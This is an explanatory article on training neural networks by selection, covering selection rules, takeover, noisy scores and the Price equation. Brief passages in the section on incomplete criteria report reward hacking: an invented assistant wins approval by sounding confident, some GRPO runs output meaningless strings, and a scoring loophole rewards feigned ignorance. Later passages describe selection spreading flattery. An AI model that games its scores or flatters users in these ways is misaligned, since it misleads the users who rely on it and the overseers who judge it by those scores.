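# Selection-based training of neural networks and the behaviour it favours

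## What it means to train a network by selection

Selection-based training methods improve neural networks by comparing whole networks with one another. A developer or an automated procedure produces a set of candidate networks (the population), gives each candidate a single number (the score), and keeps or copies the candidates that score best. These methods include genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and population-based training. A more ordinary example is a company that trains six versions of a chatbot, runs the same tests on all six and releases the one that scores best.

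The score is an estimate of how good the model is by the standard its developers care about, and that estimate can be wrong. Copying the winning network also copies all of its other properties, including those nobody measured. The safety questions about these methods mostly concern these unmeasured properties.

### Gradient descent, the usual method

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. To train a network, a developer chooses a loss, a formula that turns the network's errors on a set of examples into one number. The training program then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves each weight a short way against its own slope:

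$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $w_j$ is one weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.48. In practice the program uses a small batch of examples at a time (stochastic gradient descent) and repeats the step many thousands of times.

Gradient descent does not adjust the learning rate, the batch size or the number of layers. Yu and Zhu (2020), in *Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, use the word hyperparameters for these and all other settings that training does not adjust. Good values for them can look odd. For example, the developers of EfficientNet, an image classifier, multiplied the learning rate by 0.97 every 2.4 passes through the data, a schedule that Yu and Zhu doubt anyone could reach by hand alone. One way to choose hyperparameters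 is to train several networks under different settings and keep the best, which is already a form of selection.

### The four steps

A full cycle of selection consists of variation, evaluation, selection itself and inheritance. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) applied this cycle in almost its simplest form to networks that play Atari video games, each with more than four million weights.

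Variation makes the candidates differ. For each of a thousand candidates, Such and colleagues copied a parent network and added a new small random number to every weight. Evaluation gives each candidate a score, which here was the points it earned in a game. A single game involves luck, so they had the ten best candidates play 30 more before naming a champion. Selection decides which candidates go on. Here, a fixed number at the top of the ranking became parents and the rest dropped out. (Other selection rules differ in how strongly they favour the top.) Inheritance carries the survivors' weights forward. Each member of the next population was a copy of a randomly chosen parent with new noise added, except for one unaltered copy of the champion. After several hundred rounds or more, the networks played 13 different games roughly as well as networks trained by the leading methods of the time.

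Inheritance allows small advantages to accumulate. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested selection without it. They made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a trained language model, scored each on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and answered each new problem by a vote among those 50. For the same amount of training computation, this single round mostly matched or beat standard methods of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Gan and Isola concluded that specialists are densely packed around the weights of a large trained model.

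Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and concluded that they don't require that explanation. They left the weights unchanged and gave each candidate a fixed random preference for some word fragments over others, then scored and selected candidates and took a vote as before. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised one model from 63.3% to 81.3%, while altering the weights with the same number of candidates raised it to 74.7%. Selection can evidently work on very different sources of variation, as long as the candidates differ in a lasting way and the score reflects the difference. On strong models, however, sampling repeatedly from the unaltered network and taking a vote did about as well as the thicket method. Selection contributed mainly on weaker models, where it filtered out unreliable candidates.

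### One score for the whole model

Selection gets much less information from each measurement than gradient descent does. A gradient step on a model with seven billion weights computes seven billion slopes, one per weight, while a round of selection produces only one score per candidate. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of that size with a population of 30, so each round of training used 30 scores.

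Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, spread training over more than a thousand parallel processes. Each process had to send the others only one number per game, whereas sharing a gradient would have meant sending a number for every weight. This works because a random-number generator reproduces the same noise from the same seed, so nobody needs to transmit or store the altered networks. *DART-ES* (2026) describes a version for language models that keeps only seeds and scores, besides the model itself and some temporary working memory. Such and colleagues could record a complete evolved network in a few thousand bytes, as a list of seeds, because selection had only determined which random changes survived.

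Training by selection needs only a score for each network, and almost any measurement can supply it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a factual question in one conversation and asked in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer, then scored how well the two replies matched. They argue that backpropagation, which computes gradients, cannot work across two unconnected conversations. Evolution strategies can use this score because each candidate is a complete network before it is tested.

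A drawback of selection is that a score does not identify which weights, or which of the model's habits, produced it. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its slope is zero and plain gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Selection keeps the same weight at whatever value it happened to have in the winning network. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the scale by comparing evolution strategies with GRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning (training on rewards for a model's outputs). GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their starting values. Evolution strategies changed a far larger share, and after 500 rounds had moved the network roughly a thousand times as far.

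Evolution strategies fall between genetic algorithms and gradient methods. They shift the weights by a score-weighted average of all the random changes in the population rather than copying a winner, which is why Such and colleagues class them with the gradient methods. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) recorded long stretches of training in which every candidate scored worse than its parent while the parent kept improving. When they followed only the best of 30 candidates, the model still improved, but less. An argument about what survivors pass on therefore applies directly to genetic algorithms, but only with some care to evolution strategies.

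### Where selection takes place

Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies select over the weights themselves and need no other training. Selection can also act on networks that are still learning. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, which trains several networks side by side by gradient descent and from time to time replaces a weak one with a copy of a stronger one, slightly altering the hyperparameters. Training then has an inner loop, in which each network learns, and a slower outer loop, which selects among the networks. The two loops can optimize different quantities, and Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the measure a developer cares about is often not the one gradient descent optimizes. When they trained translation systems, the outer loop selected on BLEU, which measures overlap with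 human reference translations.

Finally, developers select among finished models. They train many networks under different settings and keep one, pick one checkpoint (a saved copy from some point in training) from a long run, or decide which of several candidates to release. There are no offspring within such a run, but if the chosen model becomes the starting point for the next one, the next one inherits from it. A commercial model can be selected in more than one of these ways.

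### A short history

Ingo Rechenberg's evolution strategy of 1965, as Dailey and colleagues recount, compared one parent with one altered offspring and kept the better. Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed the approach through the 1970s, while John Holland worked out genetic algorithms in the United States. By 1989 David Montana and Lawrence Davis were training small neural networks with a genetic algorithm, an early case that the survey *Neuroevolution in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites, but gradient descent became the standard method. Interest revived in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes using 1,440 parallel processes. Population-based training and the Atari work of Such and colleagues followed within the year. Evolved networks still had at most a few million weights. In 2025 Qiu and colleagues reported the first successful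 use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights. They claimed better results than reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Abdi and colleagues reran the comparison on two small models and four tasks and found GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, ahead in seven of the eight cases, usually by about four points or less. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also found the methods close in accuracy, though they changed the weights in different ways. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) analyses a technique that uses a compact form of noise to test very large populations at nearly the speed of ordinary use.

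### Incomplete criteria

A score is an incomplete criterion if it mismeasures what the developers care about, omits part of it, or covers too short or too narrow a stretch of the model's behaviour. In this invented example, each fault changes which model is selected. A firm has trained four customer-service assistants and wants conversations in which every answer is correct and no private data leaks. The last column gives the share of whole conversations that meet this standard. The firm cannot observe that share directly, so it must choose an assistant using one of the other columns.

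| Assistant | Customers who approve (%) | Conversations with every answer correct (%) | Correct and private in the first three replies (%) | True value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 80 | 82 | 78 |
| B | 93 | 62 | 65 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 88 | 58 | 55 |
| D | 75 | 52 | 90 | 50 |

If the firm selects by customer approval, it chooses B, which writes confidently to people who rarely check its answers, so this score mismeasures the goal. If it selects by correctness, it chooses C, which gives the best answers of the four, but the score omits privacy, and in 33 of every 100 conversations C answers everything correctly while leaking private data. If it tests only the first three replies, it chooses D, which loses the thread in longer conversations, so the test window is too short. Assistant A is the best of the four overall but ranks first on none of these scores, and the firm loses 18, 23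 or 28 points of true value depending on which one it uses. Averaging the three scores would put A first, with 80 against 75 for C, but only because each rival in this table benefits mainly from one fault, whereas a real candidate might benefit from several.

Assistant B succeeds by reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Assistant C is not reward hacking, since its answers are correct and the leaks are a by-product. Qiu and colleagues saw reward hacking when they trained a model to be concise. Their reward depended only on how an answer's length compared with that of the shortest correct answer. Under GRPO, with little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, some runs produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Their evolution-strategy runs did not, so the risk from a score that mismeasures is not specific to selection.

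Park and colleagues saw a similar loophole in their own criterion. A model scored only on how accurately it reports whether it knows the answer can get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and reporting each time that it doesn't know. They changed the score to give two points for a correct answer that the model said it knew, none for a wrong answer that it said it knew, and one point in all other cases. A model that always answers wrongly and says it doesn't know then gets half the maximum score.

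Abdi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Countdown with evolution strategies and found that it got worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, which was not part of the score. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy held steady. They tracked only one model and one older ability, so the size of the effect in other cases is unknown. Gan and Isola found a related pattern without repeated training, in which the random changes that most improved one task tended to make the model worse at others.

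Short windows often have practical causes. Salimans and colleagues capped the length of each game so that processors would not sit idle while the longest games finished, and suggested twice the average length as a workable limit. Anything a candidate would have done after the cap could not affect its score. A window can also be too narrow, with too few test cases to separate skill from luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a search that made 300 random alterations to each of 18 models, kept each model's 20 highest scorers on one set of problems, and tested those again on a separate set. On grade-school mathematics, the search found genuine improvements in 12 models and none in the other six. Without the second test, the top 20 from those six would also have looked like improvements.

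## How selection rules pick the survivors

A selection rule uses candidates' scores to choose which of them become parents. In most of the rules below, a program makes as many selections as the population has members and may select the same candidate repeatedly, so high-scoring candidates leave several copies and low-scoring ones often leave none. A candidate's fitness here is the number of copies it leaves, though much of the older literature uses "fitness" for the score itself. The same scores can produce very different fitness under different rules.

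### Selection in proportion to the score

Roulette selection gives each candidate a chance equal to its share of the total score. For $N$ candidates with scores $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the chance of selecting candidate $i$ on any one spin is

$$p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}$$

If two candidates score 60 and 50, the better one has about a 55% chance of winning each spin. The program spins the wheel $N$ times, so by luck a candidate can end up with anything from no copies to all $N$. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) describes a common remedy, stochastic universal selection, which spins the wheel once and reads it at $N$ evenly spaced points. A candidate that should get 2.3 copies on average then gets either two or three.

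Roulette selection picks candidates with probability proportional to their scores, so the odds depend on where the scale starts. If two candidates score 55 and 45, the better one has a 55% chance of being picked. Adding 1,000 points to both scores lowers that chance to 50.2%, although the gap between them is the same. The rule doesn't work with negative scores. It also favours the better candidates less as training succeeds, because the members of a good population tend to have similar scores and therefore nearly equal chances.

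The softmax form of the rule avoids the first two problems by using differences between scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta f_j}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. At $\beta = 0$ every candidate has the same chance, and at very large values the top scorer takes nearly every place. With $\beta = 0.1$, a candidate that scores 60 beats one that scores 50 in 73% of spins, and adding 1,000 to both scores leaves that percentage the same. However, a suitable $\beta$ depends on the units, since a ten-point gap on a percentage scale becomes 0.1 if the developers record scores as fractions.

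*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) used this rule to simulate developers who repeatedly select AI models by an alignment test. In the simplest version, a higher $\beta$ made the population settle sooner but hardly changed the average true value at the end, which stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 on the simulation's scale for every $\beta$ tried.

### Selection by rank

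Other rules use only the order of the scores. Truncation selection ranks the population, keeps a fixed top fraction, and draws all the parents from it. The Atari experiments by Such and colleagues used this rule. Gan and Isola's method was a single round of truncation that kept the top 1%.

In tournament selection, the program draws $k$ candidates at random, selects the one with the highest score, and repeats this until it has enough parents. If candidates can be drawn more than once, the candidate ranked $r$-th from the bottom wins any given tournament with a probability that Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, writes as

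$$p_r = \frac{r^k - (r-1)^k}{N^k}$$

In a population of 40 with tournaments of two, the best candidate gets 1.98 copies on average and the worst gets 0.025. With tournaments of five, the best gets 4.8. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, point out that tournaments are more practical for training on many machines because each tournament needs only the scores of its few contestants, while ranking needs the scores of the whole population.

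Linear ranking assigns the chances directly. The best candidate expects $b$ copies, where $b$ lies between 1 and 2, the worst expects $2-b$, and the rest fall on a straight line between them:

$$p_r = \frac{1}{N}\left[(2-b) + 2(b-1)\,\frac{r-1}{N-1}\right]$$

Goldberg and Deb showed that linear ranking with $b = 2$ and tournaments of two give the same result on average. Exponential ranking multiplies a candidate's chance by a constant $c$ for each step down the ranking. Gulayeva and colleagues note that it closely matches tournaments of $k$ when $c = (1 - 1/N)^k$, which is about 0.88 for tournaments of five among 40 candidates.

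Because these rules don't depend on the size of a lead, selection stays just as strong when the whole population scores between 89 and 90. This is useful if the small differences are real, but if they are mostly measurement error, the rules select just as strongly on that error.

### Selection intensity

To compare rules, researchers use selection intensity, which measures how far one round of selection raises the mean score, in standard deviations of the score:

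$$I = \frac{\bar f_{\text{after}} - \bar f_{\text{before}}}{\sigma}$$

The mean after selection is the mean of the selected copies, before the program alters them. For rank-based rules, $I$ depends only on the rule and the shape of the score distribution. The figures below assume a large population with normally distributed scores (a bell curve).

For tournaments, $I$ is the average value of the highest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. This is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56, for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Enlarging a tournament therefore brings diminishing returns. For truncation, if $T$ is the fraction kept, $z$ the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean, and $\phi(z)$ the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, then

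$$I = \frac{\phi(z)}{T}$$

Keeping the top 20% puts the cut-off at 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, where the standard normal curve's height is 0.280, so $I = 0.280/0.2 = 1.40$. Keeping the top 1% gives $I = 2.67$.

A program can also leave most of the population in place and replace only the weakest members. Suppose it overwrites the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20%. The removed members averaged 1.40 standard deviations below the mean and their replacements average 1.40 above it, so a fifth of the population improves by 2.80:

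$$I = 0.2 \times (1.40 + 1.40) = 0.56$$

This is almost exactly the selection intensity of a tournament of size two. Population-based training makes partial replacements of this kind, although in Jaderberg and colleagues' algorithm each network comes up for comparison separately.

The table applies these rules to a population with a mean score of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The last column gives the share of members that leave no copy.

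| Rule | Selection intensity | Mean score after one round | Members leaving no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette | 0.08 | 60.4 | 37% |
| Tournaments of two | 0.56 | 62.8 | 43% |
| Tournaments of five | 1.16 | 65.8 | 61% |
| Tournaments of ten | 1.54 | 67.7 | 73% |
| Keep the top 20%, draw parents from them at random | 1.40 | 67.0 | 80% |
| Replace the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20% | 0.56 | 62.8 | 20% |

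Roulette selection is weak here because its intensity is the standard deviation of fitness, $\sigma$, divided by the mean, which is 5/60, or about 0.08. Softmax selection has an intensity of $\beta\sigma$, so $\beta = 0.1$ would give 0.5.

Cantú-Paz's *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* distinguishes the pressure of choosing parents from the pressure of choosing which members to remove. In the last row of the table, each contributes 0.28. Removing the worst members thus selects for high scores even if the program picks parents at random. Genitor, a genetic algorithm from 1989, removed the single worst member each time it added a new one. Goldberg and Deb calculated that even with unbiased parent selection, the number of copies of the best candidate would grow about 2.7-fold while the program produced one population's worth of offspring, compared with twofold for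 ordinary tournaments of two.

Cantú-Paz also warns that rules with the same intensity can leave different amounts of variance in the scores. Tournaments of eight have an intensity of 1.42 and truncation to the top 20% has an intensity of 1.40, but the tournaments leave 37% of the variance while truncation leaves 22%. The next round of selection therefore raises the mean by less after truncation, because a given intensity has a smaller effect when the scores are closer together. For this reason, Cantú-Paz repeats a rule of thumb from earlier work, which is to prefer whichever of two equally intense rules leaves more variance.

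### Takeover and the loss of diversity

Repeated selection eventually fills a population with the descendants of one member, unless something replenishes or protects the others. Goldberg and Deb measured how fast this happens using the takeover time. They started with one copy of the best candidate, applied selection alone, and counted the rounds until its copies filled all but one place in the population.

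For tournaments the derivation is short. Let $Q_t$ be the share of the population that is not the best candidate after $t$ rounds. A tournament of $k$ produces another such member only if all $k$ contestants come from this group, so

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t^{\,k}, \qquad Q_t = Q_0^{\,k^t}$$

With $N = 40$ and $k = 2$, $Q_0$ is 39/40. The expected number of copies of the best candidate goes from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 13, 22, 32 and, after the seventh round, 38. Goldberg and Deb's approximation for large populations gives the same answer directly:

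$$t^* \approx \frac{\ln N + \ln(\ln N)}{\ln k} = \frac{3.69 + 1.31}{0.69} \approx 7.2$$

With tournaments of five, the best candidate would take over in about three rounds. Roulette selection is far slower because the best candidate's advantage over its remaining rivals keeps shrinking. If the 40 scores are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, Goldberg and Deb's equations give a takeover time of about 145 rounds.

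These are averages, and the best candidate can disappear early. In a population of 40 with tournaments of two, there is a 13% chance that the program never draws it in the first round. Developers commonly guard against this with elitism, which means carrying the top scorer forward unchanged, as Such and colleagues did. In real training the program also alters the offspring, so a descendant may rank higher or lower than its parent. The takeover time still roughly indicates when the original differences between candidates will have gone. After that, further progress depends on new random changes.

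Tobias Blickle and Lothar Thiele proposed measuring the loss of diversity in a single round, meaning the share of members that the program never selects. They estimated it at 25% for tournaments of two, but Motoki showed that their calculation did not account for chance in which members are drawn. The correct figure for a large population is 43%. Even if the program ignored scores and drew parents at random, 37% of members would leave no copies.

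This random loss is called genetic drift or selection noise. It can make a population uniform even when all candidates score the same. By a standard approximation from population genetics, a population that starts with 40 equally good candidates would all descend from one of them after roughly 80 rounds of random draws. Stochastic universal selection avoids this loss by giving equally scoring candidates exactly one copy each. A rule's intensity and noise are separate, so the developer can reduce one without changing the other.

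A population that has become uniform too early may have lost parts of a better solution. According to Goldberg and Deb, a component that contributes little to the score can vanish because the candidates carrying it were poor in other ways, while an inferior alternative spreads because it happened to be in a strong candidate. Random changes must then recreate what was lost. If one missing setting reappears in one offspring out of 100, three independent settings that are only useful together will reappear together in about one out of a million. Goldberg and Deb suggest starting with gentle selection and increasing it gradually, so that the components with the largest effects settle first. Goldberg, in *A Note on Boltzmann Tournament Selection for Genetic Algorithms*, had already designed a form of tournament that keeps candidates in softmax proportions, with a parameter the developer can adjust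 to strengthen selection over time.

### Rules that keep different kinds of candidate

Lexicase selection compares candidates on one test case at a time instead of averaging their results. To choose each parent, the program shuffles the test cases and keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first case. It then keeps the best of those on the second case, and continues until one candidate remains. If several are still tied after the last case, it picks one of them at random.

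Suppose three models are tested on arithmetic, translation and coding. Model A scores 80, 80 and 62, model B scores 95, 40 and 60, and model C scores 50, 90 and 65. Model A has the highest average, 74, so truncation or a tournament based on the average would favour it. Lexicase never selects A, because on each test another model scores higher. It selects B when arithmetic comes first, which happens a third of the time, and C otherwise. This preserves specialists, whose strengths later variation might combine, but loses a good all-rounder. When there are many pass-or-fail cases, ties are common, so a candidate usually has to do well on several cases to be selected.

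Fitness sharing also protects unusual candidates, by dividing each candidate's score among those that resemble it. Candidates in a crowded group lose part of their advantage, so a lone candidate with a moderate score can still become a parent.

Quality-diversity methods make variety part of the goal. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The developer first chooses a few measurable features of behaviour, such as a walking robot's speed and how often its feet touch the ground, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the highest-scoring candidate found so far with that behaviour. In each round, the program copies a randomly chosen candidate from the grid, alters the copy, and measures its score and behaviour. It stores the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

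Networks compete only with others in the same cell of the grid, so an excellent fast walker cannot displace a mediocre slow one. No lineage can fill the grid unless its descendants learn to behave in every way the grid distinguishes. This protects only differences in the features the developer chose. If two networks differ in some other way but land in the same cell, only one survives.

Whether such protection is worthwhile depends on the problem. Improving one good solution requires different strengths from maintaining several paths at once or crossing a "fitness valley", where candidates must get worse before they can get better. *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes* (2022) uses eight constructed tests to measure these abilities separately in six selection rules, including truncation, tournaments, fitness sharing and lexicase.

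### Noisy scores

Most scores contain some luck, from the choice of test questions or from randomness in the model's own output. If a score is the sum of a model's real quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, one round of selection raises average quality by

$$I \times \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

"Quality" here means a model's average score over endless repetitions of the same test, which may still differ from the model's true value. If quality and test error both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winners of tournaments of ten score 10.9 points above the population's mean on average, but their quality is only 5.4 points above it. The rest is luck that will vanish in a retest. Averaging four independent tests per candidate halves the error's standard deviation and raises the real gain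 to 6.9 points. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg modelled this slowdown for tournaments, and their model accurately predicted how quickly a genetic algorithm solved a simple test problem.

The choice of rule matters more when some candidates' scores vary more than others'. In *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011) analysed very large populations whose members get a fresh noisy score every round. Under roulette selection, the candidate with the highest average score eventually takes over. Under truncation, the winner is the candidate whose own scores are highest at the cut-off percentile. If the program keeps the top 10%, it compares candidates by the score each exceeds one time in ten.

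Truncation can therefore favour unreliable models. Suppose model A averages 70 with a standard deviation of 2 and model B averages 65 with a standard deviation of 10. If the program keeps the top half, A takes over because its median is higher. If it keeps the top 10%, B takes over because a tenth of its scores exceed 77.8, while a tenth of A's exceed only 72.6. The softmax rule has a similar bias that grows with $\beta$. For these two models, A takes over when $\beta$ is below about 0.10 and B takes over when it is higher.

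Goschin and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a dice game. A player adds up rolls and may stop at any time, but loses everything on rolling a four. They ran populations of 100 players that stopped at 10, 16 or 22 points. Keeping the top 10% consistently led to populations that stopped at 22, while keeping the top half favoured the cautious players that stopped at 10. Roulette selection mostly favoured 16.

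Tournaments have no fixed target under this kind of noise, and Goschin and colleagues proved that the population can cycle indefinitely. Cycles are possible because models can't always be ranked by which usually beats which. Suppose model A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9 on any test, model B 1, 6 or 8, and model C 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

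The harm from a lucky score lasts longest if the program never repeats the test, because the member can stay in the population and keep producing offspring. Ageing evolution limits this by removing the oldest member instead of the worst. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used it to search for neural network architectures, the arrangements of layers and connections. Their program drew 25 members at random from a population of 100, made an altered copy of the best one's architecture and trained the new network from scratch. It then added the new network to the population and discarded the oldest member.

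Every network disappears after a fixed number of rounds, however well it scored, so an architecture can last only if its descendants also score well after their own training. The population can lose its best member this way, a drawback that Cantú-Paz notes for removal by age in general. This matters little in an architecture search, because the program can record every network it tries and return the best at the end. On the same hardware, Real and colleagues' search found accurate architectures sooner than one based on reinforcement learning, and both did better than random search. An enlarged version of one evolved architecture, AmoebaNet-A, set a new accuracy record on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test.

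## What selection does to traits the score leaves out

Winning networks pass on all of their weights, so selection can make a trait more or less common even if nobody measured it. The size and direction of the change depend on how the trait varies with the score among the current candidates.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price published a formula that splits any such change into two parts. Take a population of $N$ networks and a trait with a numerical value, such as how often a network agrees with a user's false claim. Let $z_i$ be the trait's value in network $i$, and let $w_i$ be the network's relative fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. Copying can also alter the trait, because the program adds noise to the weights or trains the copy further. If $\Delta z_i$ is the average alteration in the copies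 of network $i$, the mean of the next population is

$$\bar z' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,(z_i + \Delta z_i)$$

Subtracting the old mean $\bar z$ gives

$$\bar z' - \bar z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,z_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,\Delta z_i$$

Relative fitness averages 1, so the first sum is the covariance of fitness and the trait, and the Price equation follows:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

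The mean of a trait changes by the trait's covariance with relative fitness, plus the average change introduced in copying, with that average weighted by how many copies each network leaves.

Suppose four networks agree with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of false claims and leave zero, one, one and two copies, respectively. The mean agreement rate is 25% among the original networks and 32.5% among the copies, so the covariance between agreement rate and number of copies is 7.5 points. If the noise then lowers the rate by 2 points in every copy, the next population averages 30.5%.

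The Price equation holds whatever caused some networks to leave more copies than others. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls it simply a notational description of change. It can't predict anything until someone supplies the covariance, but it shows what a developer would have to measure.

If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses this to derive Ronald Fisher's theorem that mean fitness rises each round by its variance divided by its mean if copying introduces no changes. In roulette selection, fitness is proportional to the score, so the mean score follows the same formula. This is why it rose only from 60 to 60.4 in the earlier comparison of rules.

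Alterations in copying can cancel such gains, and they favour tolerance of alteration, a trait that no test measures. In a model that Harris reviews, fitness falls along a bell curve around a best design, and each copy differs from its parent by a random amount. With ten adjustable settings, Harris's formula predicts that a lineage will grow in the long run at 61% of its peak's maximum rate if the peak is ten times as wide as the typical alteration, and at 95% if it is 100 times as wide. The lineage on the broader peak therefore outgrows the other even if its best design has a fitness 30% lower. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

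### Traits that rise or fall with the score

Frank writes the covariance as a slope times a variance. The slope is how much fitness rises per unit of the trait, and the variance is how much the trait differs between candidates. Selection therefore can't shift a trait that every candidate has to the same degree. With several traits, the equation uses a covariance matrix $\mathbf{M}$ and a list of slopes $\mathbf{f}$, each measuring one trait's own association with fitness while the others are held constant:

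$$\Delta \bar{\mathbf z} = \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f}$$

Suppose each standard deviation of fluency raises a network's relative fitness by 0.4, while flattery has no effect of its own on fitness but has a correlation of 0.5 with fluency. One round of selection raises mean fluency by 0.4 standard deviations and mean flattery by 0.2. Breeders and biologists call the increase in flattery a correlated response, and it can spread a trait that doesn't help any network score well.

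The calculation is simple when the score and the trait follow a joint normal distribution. If $r$ is their correlation, $\sigma_z$ the trait's standard deviation and $I$ the selection intensity, the expected change before any alteration in copying is

$$\Delta \bar z = r\,I\,\sigma_z$$

The best of 100 candidates has an expected score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, the winner's true value is on average about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. A trait that has a correlation of −0.3 with the score is on average about 0.75 standard deviations below the mean in the winner. If that trait is how often a candidate admits uncertainty when it should, and the candidates average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the winner's expected rate is about 32.5%.

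These are averages over many such contests. In any one contest, the winner has about an 8% chance of being below average in true value and about a 22% chance of being above average on the trait with the negative correlation. Weak selection is less reliable. Eicher uses a standard formula for the share of cases in which a normally distributed test signal is above average while true value is below it:

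$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, this is one in six. If a developer merely kept every model with an above-average score, one in three of the models kept would have below-average true value, or one in five at a correlation of 0.8.

### Traits with no connection to the score

A trait unrelated to the score has an expected covariance with it of zero, but in a small population the actual covariance is rarely zero. Among 20 networks, such a trait typically has a chance correlation with the score of about 0.2, positive or negative, and selection shifts the trait in that direction. Over many rounds these random shifts add up to drift.

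When selection copies whole networks, a trait that doesn't affect the score can spread to the entire population because it is copied along with everything else. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Suppose one network in a population of 40 has a habit of inserting a certain brand name, which has no effect on its score. If selection continues until the whole population descends from one of the original 40, there is a 1 in 40 chance that every member ends up with the habit (assuming that copying preserves it). Averaged over many runs, the habit becomes no more common than it was at the start, but each run ends with either all of the networks having it or none. Eicher's simulated models likewise inherit their parents' whole sets of "beliefs", so harmful ones can spread with the rest. Evolution strategies dilute the effect because they average over many candidates.

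Hitchhiking matters only if networks with similar scores differ in important ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that they often do. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is the same kind of data as the training examples but isn't used in training. The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days $D$ that they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. A rate of 1.3 per day with one infectious day fits the same early data as a rate of 0.35 with 20 infectious days, since both give a growth rate of 0.3. But about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and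 58% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On held-out photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If those accuracies were normally distributed, the best of the 50 would be over 5 points better than average on pixelated photographs. Selecting the classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy would capture little of that gain, because D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on pixelated photographs, though 50 models are too few to rule out a modest one. In a group of 30 larger classifiers, ordinary accuracy did help predict accuracy on photographs of objects in unusual settings, with a rank correlation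 of 0.47.

The same study fine-tuned 100 copies of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

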